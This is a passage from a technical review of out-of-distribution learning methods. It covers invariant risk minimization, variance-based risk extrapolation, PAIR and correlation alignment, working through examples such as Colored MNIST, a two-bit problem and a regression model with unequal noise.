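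Their remedy is to compare environments directly and require E[fY] to be the same in all of them. In the two-bit problem, this means that au + bv is constant, which forces b = 0. But the condition assumes that the label has the same distribution in every environment, as the paper acknowledges. The regression example violates this assumption because the variance of Y doubles between s = 10 and s = 20. There, E[fY] = (a + 2b)s, which is the same in both environments only if it is zero, so f must be uncorrelated with Y. The best such predictor always outputs 0, so it uses neither the cause of Y nor its effect.

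Another repair is to check more than one average. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, penalize a classifier for poor calibration in each environment. A classifier is calibrated if, among all cases to which it assigns probability p, a fraction p have the label. On the two-bit problem, this penalty is zero in both environments only for the exact IRM predictor and the constant predictor. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that combining the IRMv1 penalty with a penalty on the variance of the risks also removes the false solutions from every two-bit problem.

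### More environments do not help

Adding more environments can't rule out the false solution in the two-bit problem. The formulas for a and b contain only u, not the colour rate, so the same predictor has zero penalty in every environment with α = 0.1, whatever its colour rate.

Only the risk term can rule out the false solution, and whether it does depends on the average colour rate. The false solution has a loss of 0.25 − 0.165v, compared with 0.18 for exact IRM, so its loss is lower whenever the colour disagrees with the label less than about 28.8% of the time on average. Kamath and colleagues therefore conclude that IRMv1 reaches the same wrong answer even with infinitely many training environments, if their colour rates are all below 0.28. Adding environments with higher rates helps only if it raises the average above the 28.8% threshold. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the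 rates of 0.11 and 0.4 are far apart, but IRMv1 still selects the false solution because they average 0.255.

This qualifies a more encouraging finding about text classifiers. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) varied the gap in a spurious correlation's strength between two training environments while keeping the midpoint fixed. A small gap was often enough for IRM to begin discarding the shortcut, and out-of-distribution accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. But a wide gap makes a spurious feature easier to detect only if the penalty responds to it. In the failing two-bit problem, widening the gap around a fixed midpoint doesn't change the limit of IRMv1, because the four solutions and their average losses stay the same.

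The theorem for linear models does not apply either, because these environments differ in only one parameter and so fail the theorem's diversity condition, no matter how many environments there are.

The regression example has no such false solution, but a small change produces one. We keep s = 10 in both environments but let the effect of Y on X2 differ, so that X2 is Y plus noise in the first environment and 2Y plus noise in the second. The predictor −0.76·X1 + 0.59·X2 then has zero penalty in both. Its risks are 15.9 and 4.1, which average exactly 10, the same as for "predict X1". In the limit, neither term of the objective distinguishes the two predictors, although the first has a negative weight on the cause. A third environment with another strength of effect would distinguish them. How much additional environments help therefore depends on how they differ, not just on how many there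 are.

### What accuracy hides, and what real networks do

In the failing case, all three predictors give a positive output when X1 = 1 and a negative one when X1 = −1. They therefore make the same yes-or-no predictions, which are right 90% of the time in both training and test, so comparing their accuracy can't show which one depends on the colour. Their predictions differ only in confidence, which affects the loss but not the accuracy. Huh and Baidya give the general rule that, in such problems, accuracy is the same as if the spurious weight were zero, as long as the weight on the invariant bit exceeds the size of the weight on the spurious one.

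This would mislead anyone who uses the outputs as probabilities, or who takes equal accuracy across environments as evidence that a model ignores colour. It might matter little to someone who needs only the sign of the output.

Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on a Colored MNIST with rates matching the two-bit problem. IRMv1 did about as well as ERM there, no better, although the two-bit calculation suggests it would do worse.

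The small size of the penalty may explain this. For the ERM predictor of the second case, the derivatives in the two training environments are about 0.0013 and −0.0013, and their squares add up to 3.5 millionths. The penalty weight has to exceed roughly 2,000 before the false solution has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM predictor. With 25,000 examples per environment, sampling error typically shifts each derivative by about 0.002, which is larger than the derivative itself. The penalty therefore does little to reliably move a network away from the ERM solution in any direction.

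Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a general version of this weakness. If the total training loss is at most δ, then the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L bounds how fast the derivative changes with the multiplier. The bound holds because a loss cannot be negative, and a steep slope at a low loss would let a small change in the multiplier push the loss below zero. A model that fits its training data well therefore has a small penalty, whichever features it uses.

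At high penalty weights, networks can also fail in the opposite way. Huh and Baidya found that IRMv1 with the usual penalty often drove their networks to "always 0". On a Colored MNIST with less label noise than the original, its cross-entropy loss was 0.69 in both training and test, the same as assigning each class a probability of 50%. A different optimizer, which adjusts how strongly each constraint is enforced during training, avoided the collapse and reached an accuracy of 93% in training and 91% at test. The network looked nearly invariant by accuracy, but its loss rose from 0.17 in training to 0.47 at test. ERM had a test loss of 0.73, and a network trained on data with uninformative colours had 0.24.

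Wald and colleagues tested whether the penalty is at least useful as a diagnostic. They trained 300 models on Colored MNIST, 100 with each of three methods, and measured each model's calibration error and IRMv1 penalty on held-out data from the training environments. Calibration error had a correlation of −0.92 with out-of-distribution accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the penalty. A low penalty is therefore some evidence of robustness, but weaker evidence than low calibration error, which is measured by checking the outputs value by value.

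### Choosing between two invariant predictors

So far exact IRM has given the right answer, but Kamath and colleagues show that it can also choose the worse of two truly invariant predictors. Invariance does not fix how often each value of the representation occurs, so an invariant predictor's loss can still change between environments.

Suppose half the patients in every hospital are ill, and there are two tests for the illness. Test A is sometimes inconclusive, equally often for ill and healthy patients, but when it gives a result, it is wrong 5% of the time. Test B always gives a result and is wrong 20% of the time. Both tests are invariant. However, how often they are wrong about the same patient differs between hospitals, so no rule combining them is invariant.

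With the same loss as before, test B has a loss of 0.32 everywhere. If test A is inconclusive for 10% of patients in one training hospital and 20% in the other, its average loss is 0.16, and exact IRM selects it. In a hospital where test A is inconclusive for 90% of patients, its loss is 0.46. Test B would have been the safer choice there, but the training data contain no sign of this, and the IRM objective ranks invariant predictors by their training loss.

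Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give conditions that exclude such cases. They suppose that the possible environments include *every* distribution in which the label has a given relation to one part of the input, X1. No other part of the input can then have a stable relation to the label, because some environment will break it, and every invariant representation must be a function of X1. Test B would no longer count as invariant. With nothing to compete with X1, exact IRM minimizes the worst-case risk, provided that the training data cover all values of X1, the representation has more dimensions than X1, and the relation between X1 and the label is continuous. (For classification, a requirement that no value of X1 determine the label with certainty replaces this last condition.)

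The theorem also assumes that any representation invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments, which is most of what one would like to prove. Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody has found conditions on the training environments that guarantee this in their setting.

### Smoothly varying environments and sampling error

For a narrower class of problems, Kamath and colleagues do give such a guarantee. It covers environments whose distributions depend analytically on some parameter, meaning that a convergent power series describes the dependence around each value. In the two-bit problem, this parameter is the colour rate β. An analytic function that is constant on any interval, however short, is constant everywhere, so a relation that holds exactly over a small range of environments also holds in environments quite unlike those in training. In the two-bit problem,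 any two different colour rates are enough for exact IRM to reject every predictor that uses the colour.

The result does not fix IRMv1, because the problem is the gradient condition itself. That condition also extends from the training environments to all the others, but the false solution satisfies it at every colour rate.

The guarantee also fails on a finite sample. In principle it works for colour rates of 0.2 and 0.2001, but only because any difference counts as proof that a relation is not invariant. Once sampling noise makes the measured rates for the shape differ too, "always 0" is the only predictor left, as Kamath and colleagues point out. A learner therefore has to tolerate enough discrepancy to accept the shape, but not so much that it also accepts the colour.

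The gradient condition is less brittle because sampling error moves its solutions instead of eliminating them, but it can move them a long way. Suppose that in the first case, where IRMv1 succeeds, the shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in the first sample and 26% in the second. An error of one percentage point is typical with 2,000 examples per environment. The solution shifts from 0.5·X1 to about 0.40·X1 − 0.07·X2, so the weight on the shape falls by a fifth and the weight on the colour becomes slightly negative.

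## Variance penalties: making the loss equal in every environment

IRMv1 never compares losses across environments. In the two-bit problem where it fails, this comparison would have exposed its false solution, which has a loss of 0.151 in one training environment and 0.167 in the other. The invariant predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, by David Krueger and colleagues, turns this comparison into a training method.

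### Mixtures with negative weights

The method starts from worst-case training. A mixture of the training environments has a risk equal to the weighted average of their risks, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the environment with the highest risk. Krueger and colleagues enlarge the set of mixtures by allowing negative weights. Their first version, MM-REx, minimizes

the maximum of Σ_e λ_e R_e(f) over all weights λ_e that sum to 1 and are at least λ_min,

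where λ_min is zero or negative. The worst choice gives the weight λ_min to every environment except the one with the highest risk. With m environments, the objective is therefore

(1 − mλ_min) · max_e R_e(f) + λ_min · Σ_e R_e(f).

For two environments and λ_min = −1, this is twice the higher risk minus the lower one.

Negative weights extrapolate beyond the training data. In Colored MNIST, weights of 8 and −7 combine the training environments' colour-flip rates of 20% and 10% into 90%, the rate in the test environment. The environments differ only in this rate, so any model's expected test loss is exactly eight times its expected loss in the first environment minus seven times its expected loss in the second.

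The colour-only classifier with 85% confidence has a cross-entropy loss of 0.51 in the first environment and 0.34 in the second, and the line through these two losses extrapolates to 1.72 at test. The digit-only classifier has a loss of 0.56 everywhere. Moving from colour to digit raises the loss in the easier environment from 0.34 to 0.56. MM-REx is designed to do this, because a low loss there makes the line steeper and so raises the extrapolated loss at test.

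The extrapolation doesn't have to reach the test environment. Weights of 4 and −3 give a colour rate of 50%, at which colour carries no information, so no predictor can do better there than the digit-only one. Because the digit-only predictor's loss is the same all along the line, it is the solution of MM-REx for any λ_min of −3 or lower. Colour rates above 100% don't correspond to any real data set, because some of the probabilities would be negative.

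The second version, V-REx, replaces the maximum with a smooth penalty:

average of the R_e(f) + β · variance of the R_e(f).

The paper uses the sum of the risks instead of their average, which only rescales β. At β = 0 the objective is ERM, and as β grows, the risks have to become equal. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler and more stable to train than MM-REx.

### Colored MNIST with and without a shift in the inputs

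Krueger and colleagues ran the Colored MNIST program of Arjovsky and colleagues with all its settings unchanged except the penalty. V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7% ± 0.9 and MM-REx 66.1% ± 1.5, compared with 66.9% for IRM. Minimizing the larger training risk, without negative weights, gave only 22.3%. The settings were tuned on the test environment, which weakens these results as it does those of the original experiment.

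The same settings suited both penalties, which is perhaps unsurprising. For the colour-only classifier, the two risks each differ from their average by 0.087, and the derivatives in the IRMv1 penalty are the same size.

The methods differ more when the distribution of the inputs changes too. If that is the only change, the full input is an invariant representation, so IRM has no advantage over ERM. V-REx can still help. Suppose a model must guess, without useful inputs, whether a case is serious. Missing a serious case gives a loss of 4 and a false alarm gives a loss of 1, and 10% of cases are serious in one environment and 15% in the other. ERM never guesses "serious". Its average training loss is 0.5, but its loss is 3.6 where 90% of cases are serious. Only a rule that guesses "serious" 80% of the time has equal risks in both environments. That rule has a loss of 0.8 for any mix of cases,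 and no other rule has a worst-case loss that low.

To test this on images, Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differed in the share of low digits, the share of particular digits, or the shades of red and green. V-REx was more accurate than IRM in all three. They then tried 340 random settings for each method. Under strong shifts, V-REx beat random guessing in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in the three variants, and IRM never did. Under milder shifts, V-REx succeeded less often than IRM. V-REx also did better than IRM and ERM on two simulated robot-control tasks, where each observation included a noise-free copy of part of the robot's state, multiplied by a factor that varied between environments.

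The timing of the penalty also mattered. A strong penalty at the start of training pushes the network toward a constant output. Once the network has memorized its training data, all its losses are near zero, so their variance is too and the penalty has little effect. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the penalty when accuracy on held-out data from the training environments begins to lag behind training accuracy. They derived this rule from Colored MNIST runs and did not test it on another task.

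### What the penalty weight means

It is hard to say what a given β in V-REx stands for. Doubling the loss function doubles the average but quadruples the variance, so the same β then enforces equality more strongly. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, use the square root of the variance, the standard deviation, and minimize

average of the R_e(f) + λ · standard deviation of the R_e(f).

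This objective also comes from a worst mixture, but the constraint limits how far the weights as a whole can depart from equality, rather than setting a lower limit on each one. With n environments and weights q_e, the average of (nq_e − 1)² must be at most λ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the risk under the worst mixture in this set is exactly the risk above, provided the weights can be as negative as needed. So λ measures the size of the set of mixtures that the model has to handle.

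For two environments, the objective is identical to MM-REx with λ = 1 − 2λ_min. When λ = 1, the objective equals the risk in the worse training environment. In Colored MNIST, raising λ to 7 extends the worst case to the environment where colour is uninformative, and raising λ to 15 extends it to the test environment.

Xie and colleagues also interpret the objective statistically. If the n training environments are a random sample from a population of environments and n is large, then for a fixed model the objective exceeds the average risk over the population with probability Φ(λ√n), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. They therefore suggest λ = 1.96/√n, or 1.13 for three environments, which should give a probability of 97.5%. The approximation is inaccurate for a sample as small as three, where the true probability is about 87% even if the risks are normally distributed.

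Bounding the average risk is also a much weaker aim than invariance. For the two environments of Colored MNIST, the rule gives λ = 1.39, which extrapolates only to a colour rate of 22%. The objective is then 0.54 for the colour-only classifier and 0.56 for the digit-only one, so minimising it still selects the colour-only classifier. A weight that suits moderate variation between environments may be far too small to remove a spurious feature.

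Making the risks equal helps only if they are kept low. Xie and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST to hold the loss in both environments at a preset value, first 0.5 and later 5,000. The best accuracy was almost the same whether or not the digit carried any information about the label, so the networks apparently ignored the digit. When the loss was held at 0.5, they predicted the label that the colour indicated, and at 5,000 they predicted the opposite label.

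### When equal risks identify the causes

Krueger and colleagues prove that, in some linear models, equal risks are enough to find the causes of the target. Each variable in these models is a weighted sum of others plus Gaussian noise. The theorem assumes that:

- the inputs include every direct cause of Y;
- the environments differ only by interventions on the inputs, which leave the equation for Y and its noise unchanged;
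- Y is equally noisy at all values of the inputs.

Suppose that, for each input, the environments include three interventions that hold it at three different values. If a linear predictor has the same mean squared error in every environment, its weights are the true causal ones.

The proof uses the input furthest downstream among those with a wrong weight. When an intervention holds this input at x, the risk is a quadratic function of x. A quadratic takes the same value at no more than two points, so interventions at three different values cannot all give equal risks. In the regression example with the noise in Y fixed, holding X2 at c adds b²c² to the risk of aX1 + bX2. The values c and −c give the same risk for any b, but a third value gives that risk only if b is 0.

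Invariant causal prediction compares the whole distribution of the residuals, while this theorem uses only their mean square. However, it requires three targeted interventions per input, or 60 for a problem with 20 inputs. A second theorem covers nonlinear models, but it requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs, and Krueger and colleagues present it only as an aid to understanding.

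### Two examples with opposite results

V-REx gives the right answer in the failing two-bit problem. The risks of aX1 + bX2 are equal in the two environments only if b = 0 or a = 1.25, and among these predictors, the invariant one, 0.8·X1, has the lowest loss. V-REx approaches it as β increases, and the weight on the colour, b, falls from 0.25 under ERM to 0.12 at β = 1,000 and 0.03 at β = 10,000. If the penalty is the standard deviation instead of the variance, b is exactly zero from λ = 11, where the extrapolation reaches a colour rate of 50%.

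In the regression example, V-REx gives the wrong answer. The risk of aX1 + bX2 is

s[(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²] + b²,

which is the same at s = 10 and s = 20 only if both squares vanish, so a = 0 and b = 1. "Predict X2" has a risk of 1 in both environments, while "predict X1" has risks of 10 and 20. The variance penalty thus strengthens ERM's reliance on X2.

This happens because MM-REx extrapolates toward higher risk. With λ_min = −1, it guards against s = 30, where the best weights are 1/31 on X1 and 30/31 on X2. As s grows, X2 becomes even more useful for prediction relative to X1. Environments that favour X1, such as the one with s = 0.1, lie in the opposite direction, where risks are lower, so they don't affect the worst case. In the two-bit problem, by contrast, the spurious feature becomes less useful as risk increases.

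Krueger and colleagues analyse this regression model in general and show that the outcome depends on which noise changes. In the first training environment, X1 and the noise in Y have variance 10, and the noise in X2 has variance 1. The table shows the predictor each method approaches at a high penalty weight when the second environment doubles one or two of these variances.

| What doubles in the second environment | V-REx | IRMv1 |
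|---|---|---|
| Noise in X2 | X1 | X1 |
| Variance of X1 | 0.09·X1 + 0.91·X2 | 0.09·X1 + 0.91·X2 |
| Noise in Y | X2 | −0.11·X1 + X2 |
| Variance of X1 and noise in Y (the original example) | X2 | X1 |

IRMv1 is therefore not a general remedy for unequal noise. When only the noise in Y changes, it rejects X2 but accepts a predictor nearly identical to X2. Exact IRM would accept this predictor too.

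Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness in larger regression tests modelled on those of Arjovsky and colleagues. V-REx recovered the true weights about as well as IRM when the noise in the effects varied, but when the noise in the target varied, its mean squared error on the weights of the non-causal inputs reached 19.2 in one version, compared with 0.10 for IRM.

They tried to correct for this by subtracting the variance of Y from each environment's risk, but it didn't work. The regression example suggests why. The variance of Y there is 2s, and after subtracting it, "always 0" has the same adjusted risk in every environment but "predict X1" does not. Subtracting only the noise variance, s, would make V-REx select "predict X1". But finding the noise variance requires already knowing how well the causes of Y predict Y.

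A variance penalty thus cannot distinguish an environment that is intrinsically harder from one in which a spurious feature works less well. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves a related result for another model, in which a predictor that uses spurious features can have equal risks in all training environments and a lower average risk than the best invariant predictor. The spurious predictor then has the lower V-REx objective at every penalty weight.

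### Combining the two penalties

Chen and colleagues respond by using both penalties at once. In the two-bit problem, a zero IRMv1 penalty means that E[f²] = E[fY] in each environment. Because Y² is always 1, equal risks mean that E[f²] − 2E[fY] is the same in both environments. Together, these conditions make E[fY] the same in both, which Huh and Baidya require directly, so only "always 0" and the invariant predictor remain.

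This argument holds only if E[Y²] is the same in every environment. In the regression example, E[Y²] doubles between environments and no predictor satisfies both conditions, so the result depends on the two penalty weights. The combined objective is lower for "predict X1" than for the ERM solution only if the IRMv1 weight is more than about 36 times the variance weight. The combination therefore protects against unequal noise only if someone already knows which penalty to trust.

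A third term in the objective also makes the weights harder to tune, and a fixed weighted sum may be unable to reach the desired compromise with any choice of weights. Chen and colleagues' method, Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization (PAIR), therefore adjusts the weights during training. It first minimizes the average loss alone, then combines the gradients of the three terms at each step to move their values toward preset ratios. The table gives PAIR's test accuracy on Colored MNIST with the original rates and with those of the failing two-bit problem.

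| Method | Original rates | Failing rates |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| Both penalties, PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Ideal invariant model | 75% | 90% |

Most of the gain at the failing rates comes from the variance penalty. With fixed weights, adding the IRMv1 penalty made V-REx slightly worse, and PAIR's advantage over V-REx is less than one standard deviation. Sampling error may explain why V-REx did so much better than IRMv1. In the two-bit version of this problem, the ERM predictor's risk differs between environments by 0.011, which is about three times the typical sampling error with 25,000 examples per environment. The derivatives in the IRMv1 penalty, however, are smaller than their typical sampling error.

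Chen and colleagues keep the IRMv1 penalty because V-REx works less well when the environments are similar. As they moved the colour rate of one training environment toward that of the other, V-REx's accuracy fell more sharply than IRMv1's. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) found that PAIR also gave more trustworthy probabilities on Colored MNIST, with calibration about as good in the unseen environment as in training. The same was true of IRMv1 alone.

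### A recent use in recommendation

*RMBRec* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the variance penalty to online shopping. Its system predicts what a customer will buy, learning from past purchases and also from what customers view, save or put in their carts. Each type of behaviour is an environment, and the penalty is the variance of the system's ranking loss across these environments. The evaluation measures how often a customer's latest purchase, held out from training, appears among the system's ten best guesses.

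| Penalty | Taobao | TMall | Beibei |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 13.6% | 8.7% |
| IRMv1 | 14.6% | 14.1% | 9.1% |
| V-REx | 14.6% | 15.5% | 9.2% |

Both penalties helped on all three shopping sites, but V-REx was clearly better than IRMv1 only on TMall. The test covers new purchases by the same customers, so it is weak evidence of performance in an unseen environment. There is also no obvious reason for the losses to be equal, since a casual view is a noisier sign of a customer's taste than a purchase.

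The results on TMall show how much the choice of environments can matter. The site recorded only 1,996 additions to carts, compared with 1.8 million views, and almost no purchases followed a cart addition. The variance penalty still counts the cart data as a full environment. When Cai and colleagues removed these data, the success rate rose from 15.5% to 19.0%, a larger gain than the penalty had brought.

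## Correlation alignment: matching feature covariances

Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares features without using labels, whereas the IRMv1 and variance penalties compare losses or their derivatives, which depend on the labels. CORAL is older than either penalty and was designed for a different problem, unsupervised domain adaptation. The task there is to train a classifier for a target environment using labelled data from a source environment and only unlabelled data from the target.

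### Whitening and recolouring

Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, point out that scaling every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 can still leave two data sets different, because the features may be correlated differently in each. Their later chapter *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) gives the example of Western films, in which most people wear hats, so a feature that detects heads may be correlated with one that detects hats.

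CORAL matches the source features' covariances to the target's in two steps. Let C_S and C_T be the covariance matrices of the source and target features. *Whitening* multiplies the source features by C_S^(−1/2), which makes them uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. *Recolouring* then multiplies them by C_T^(1/2), which gives them the covariance C_T. One trains an ordinary classifier on the transformed source features, with their original labels, and applies it directly to the target data.

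Take two features that have variance 1 in both environments, with a correlation of 0.6 in the source and −0.6 in the target:

C_S = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]] and C_T = [[1, −0.6], [−0.6, 1]].

Whitening and recolouring together multiply each source example by

C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2) = [[1.25, −0.75], [−0.75, 1.25]].

CORAL moves an example at (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) and one at (1, −1) to (2, −2). The two features are often high together in the source but rarely in the target, so CORAL pulls examples where both are high toward the centre.

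The published algorithm first adds 1 to each diagonal entry of both matrices, because real covariance matrices often have no inverse. This weakens the alignment considerably here, so the correlation falls only from 0.6 to 0.07. Sun and colleagues found that adding 1 made little difference to accuracy on their own data.

"Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation" warns that whitening both data sets, which may seem simpler, fails when source and target occupy different subspaces of the feature space. Whitening rescales each data set along the directions in which it varies, but it doesn't align the source's directions with the target's.

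### From a transformation to a penalty

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned the method into a penalty for training neural networks. The same network processes source and target data, and the penalty is

(1/(4d²)) · ‖C_S − C_T‖²,

where d is the number of features and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A covariance matrix has d² entries, so this is a quarter of their average squared difference. In the example above, two of the four entries differ by 1.2, which gives a penalty of 2 · 1.44/16 = 0.18. The full objective adds the penalty, times a weight λ, to the classification loss on the source data. The network computes both covariance matrices from its current training batch.

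Without the classification loss, the network could reduce the penalty to zero by mapping every input to the same point. Sun and Saenko chose λ so that the two terms were about equal at the end of training. They tested the method on photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources (Amazon's website, a digital SLR camera and a webcam), using each source in turn as the labelled one. Accuracy on the unlabelled target averaged 72.1%, compared with 70.1% without adaptation and 70.4% for the original CORAL. Most of the gain came when the labelled pictures were from Amazon. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.4% when the labelled pictures were from Amazon and the target pictures were from the webcam, but it hardly changed between the two cameras.

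The penalty can also compare labelled training environments when there are no target data. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) writes it for two environments as the squared difference between their feature covariances. With more environments, one can sum these differences over all pairs. The version in DomainBed, a suite for comparing such methods introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), also matches the feature means. The labels from every environment are used in the classification loss but not in the penalty.

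This is harder than adaptation. Recolouring can align two known environments, but it cannot match the training data to an unseen one. The network must instead learn features whose means and covariances are already the same in all the training environments, in the hope that they will also be the same in a new one.

The penalty depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature divides the penalty by 16, so the example's 0.18 becomes 0.011. In Deep CORAL the penalty acts on the last layer, which outputs the class scores, and shrinking these scores makes the predictions less confident. In DomainBed it acts on the representation, and the classifier that follows can undo the shrinkage with larger weights. The penalty can then become very small without changing the predictions, unless something else limits the size of the weights. Arjovsky and colleagues prevented a similar problem in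 IRMv1 by fixing the classifier.

### The regression example

The inputs of the regression example have mean 0 in both environments, so only their covariance matters. It is

[[s, s], [s, 2s + 1]],

and the variance of a linear feature aX1 + bX2 is

s[(a + b)² + b²] + b².

This is the same at s = 10 and s = 20 only if the bracketed term is zero, so a = b = 0. Exact matching therefore leaves only the feature that is always 0, which discards the cause X1 along with the effect X2.

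At a finite penalty weight, the outcome depends on where the penalty acts. If it acts on a representation whose scale is free, the network can keep the ERM predictor and shrink its features. If it acts on the prediction itself, the lowest value of the average risk plus λ times the penalty gives these predictors:

| Penalty weight λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 |
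| 1 | 0.013 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.0008 | 0.11 |
| limit | 0 | 0 |

Both weights shrink, but the weight on the cause shrinks faster, so almost all the remaining weight is on the effect. Fixing the scale of the feature does not help either. Among features with a² + b² = 1, the one whose variance changes least is 0.85·X1 − 0.53·X2, which has a correlation of only about −0.22 with Y.

A nonlinear network can also use features such as the sign of X1, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability in both environments and so passes the test exactly. The sign of X2 also passes, and it predicts Y better in both environments. The classification or regression loss determines which of the passing features the network uses, so here the network would use the effect, X2.

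The original CORAL, applied as adaptation, also does harm here. Suppose the labelled data come from s = 10, the unlabelled data from s = 20, and X1 is the only input. Recolouring multiplies the source values of X1 by √2 to match their spread in the target, but leaves Y unchanged. The regression on the transformed data has a weight of 0.71 instead of 1, and its risk in the target is 21.7, compared with 20 for the unadapted rule "predict X1". The risk rises because the cause itself varies more in the target and Y varies with it, whereas CORAL rescales X1 as if only its measurement had changed.

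### When the proportions of the labels differ

CORAL can penalize even a feature that determines the label perfectly. Suppose the label is coded as +1 or −1 and the feature equals the label. If 50% of the labels are positive in one environment and 90% in another, the feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the first, and a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36 in the second. CORAL penalizes both differences. If the proportions were 10% and 90%, the variances would be equal, and the version that compares only covariances would not detect the change.

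Matching the means forces some prediction error here, because the average label is 0 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. If the features have the same means in both environments, any linear predictor built on them has the same average output in both. The best compromise is an average output of 0.4, so the mean squared error over the two environments is at least 0.16, whereas the perfect feature would have given no error.

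Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, prove a more general result about methods that match whole distributions. Let J_Y be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two environments' label distributions, a measure of difference that is 0 for identical distributions, and J_Φ the divergence between their feature distributions. If J_Φ is no larger than J_Y, the classifier's error rates in the two environments add up to at least

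½(√J_Y − √J_Φ)².

This lower limit on the error rises as the features match more closely. If labels are 50% positive in one environment and 90% positive in the other, perfect matching gives a limit of about 0.07 when the divergence is measured in bits. The earlier argument that matched features force matched predictions gives a stronger limit of 0.4, but the theorem also covers imperfect matching and any number of classes.

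### Matching given the label

A natural fix is to compare the features separately for each label. The perfect feature then matches across environments whatever the label proportions are, because its value is fixed once the label is known. When all the training environments have labels, this can be done by computing a covariance matrix for each class in each environment.

In adaptation the target labels are missing, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues reweight the source. If the features have the same distribution given the label in both domains, weighting each source class by the ratio of its target frequency to its source frequency reproduces the target's feature distribution. In the example, positives get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and negatives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The reweighted source feature has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36, as in the target.

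The weights can be estimated without target labels. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of each class in the source. If it labels 74% of the target cases positive, the weights w₊ and w₋ must satisfy

0.4w₊ + 0.1w₋ = 0.74 and 0.1w₊ + 0.4w₋ = 0.26,

where the coefficients are the shares of source cases with each combination of prediction and true label. The solution is again 1.8 and 0.2. This assumes that the classifier makes the same kinds of error in the target, which follows if the features have the same distribution given the label.

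Under this assumption, matching can need far fewer environments than IRM. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) study a model in which the invariant features are Gaussian with the same mean and covariance given the label in every environment, while the means and covariances of the spurious features vary. Their algorithm removes spurious dimensions in rounds. Each round uses a new group of environments and keeps as many dimensions as possible while requiring their second moments given the label to agree across that group. A spurious feature that matches by accident in one round is therefore unlikely to survive the next. With high probability, the algorithm recovers the best invariant classifier, and the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious dimensions. Chen and colleagues also prove that ERM and IRM can fail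 whenever there are no more environments than spurious dimensions.

This supports the idea behind CORAL more than CORAL itself. The algorithm matches features given the label, and it allows only projections that preserve lengths, so it can't lower the mismatch by shrinking the features. It also requires the number of invariant dimensions in advance.

Matching features given the label can fail when the features cause the label, as the regression example showed. Arjovsky and colleagues show that label noise creates the same problem in classification. Suppose a binary input X equals the label 75% of the time, whatever the value of X, and that X is 1 in 50% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other. The probability of the label given X, which a predictor needs, is the same in both environments. But among cases with label 1, X is 1 in 75% of cases in the first environment and 92% in the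 second, so the method would discard X. They prove that, for a discrete input of this kind, almost any change in its distribution makes the method reject every useful invariant representation.

### When covariance matching is reasonable

Which comparison suits a problem depends on how the data arise. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, consider problems in which some hidden factor affects the inputs but not the label, and its association with the label changes between environments. They prove that only three families of causal structure are possible, and illustrate each with an example:

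- **Eye disease in photographs of the retina.** The disease affects the photograph, and so do the lighting and the camera. The features that these do not affect have the same distribution given the label in every clinic.
- **Whether readers find a product review helpful.** The text influences the label, and how upbeat people are may affect both the writing and the votes. The features of the text that mood does not affect have the same distribution for every type of product.
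- **Disease status from many medical tests.** Some tests reflect causes of the disease and others its effects. The label has the same distribution given the causes in every hospital, which is the kind of invariance that invariant causal prediction seeks.

CORAL's comparison applies directly to the reviews. It also applies to the retinal photographs if every clinic has the same proportion of patients with the disease, because features with the same distribution across clinics given the label then also have the same overall distribution across clinics.

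Imposing both conditions is not a safe option. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, note that the two are generally incompatible, and that imposing the wrong one may fail to remove the unwanted dependence or may discard useful information. If the label has two values whose proportions differ between environments, features that satisfy both conditions must have the same distribution for positive and negative cases, so they carry no information about the label.

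CORAL is therefore most reasonable when the environments differ in style but have similar distributions of labels and their causes. Pictures of the same objects from different cameras nearly meet this condition. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that in six of DomainBed's seven data sets, the environment changes the images but probably carries little information about how an image relates to its label.

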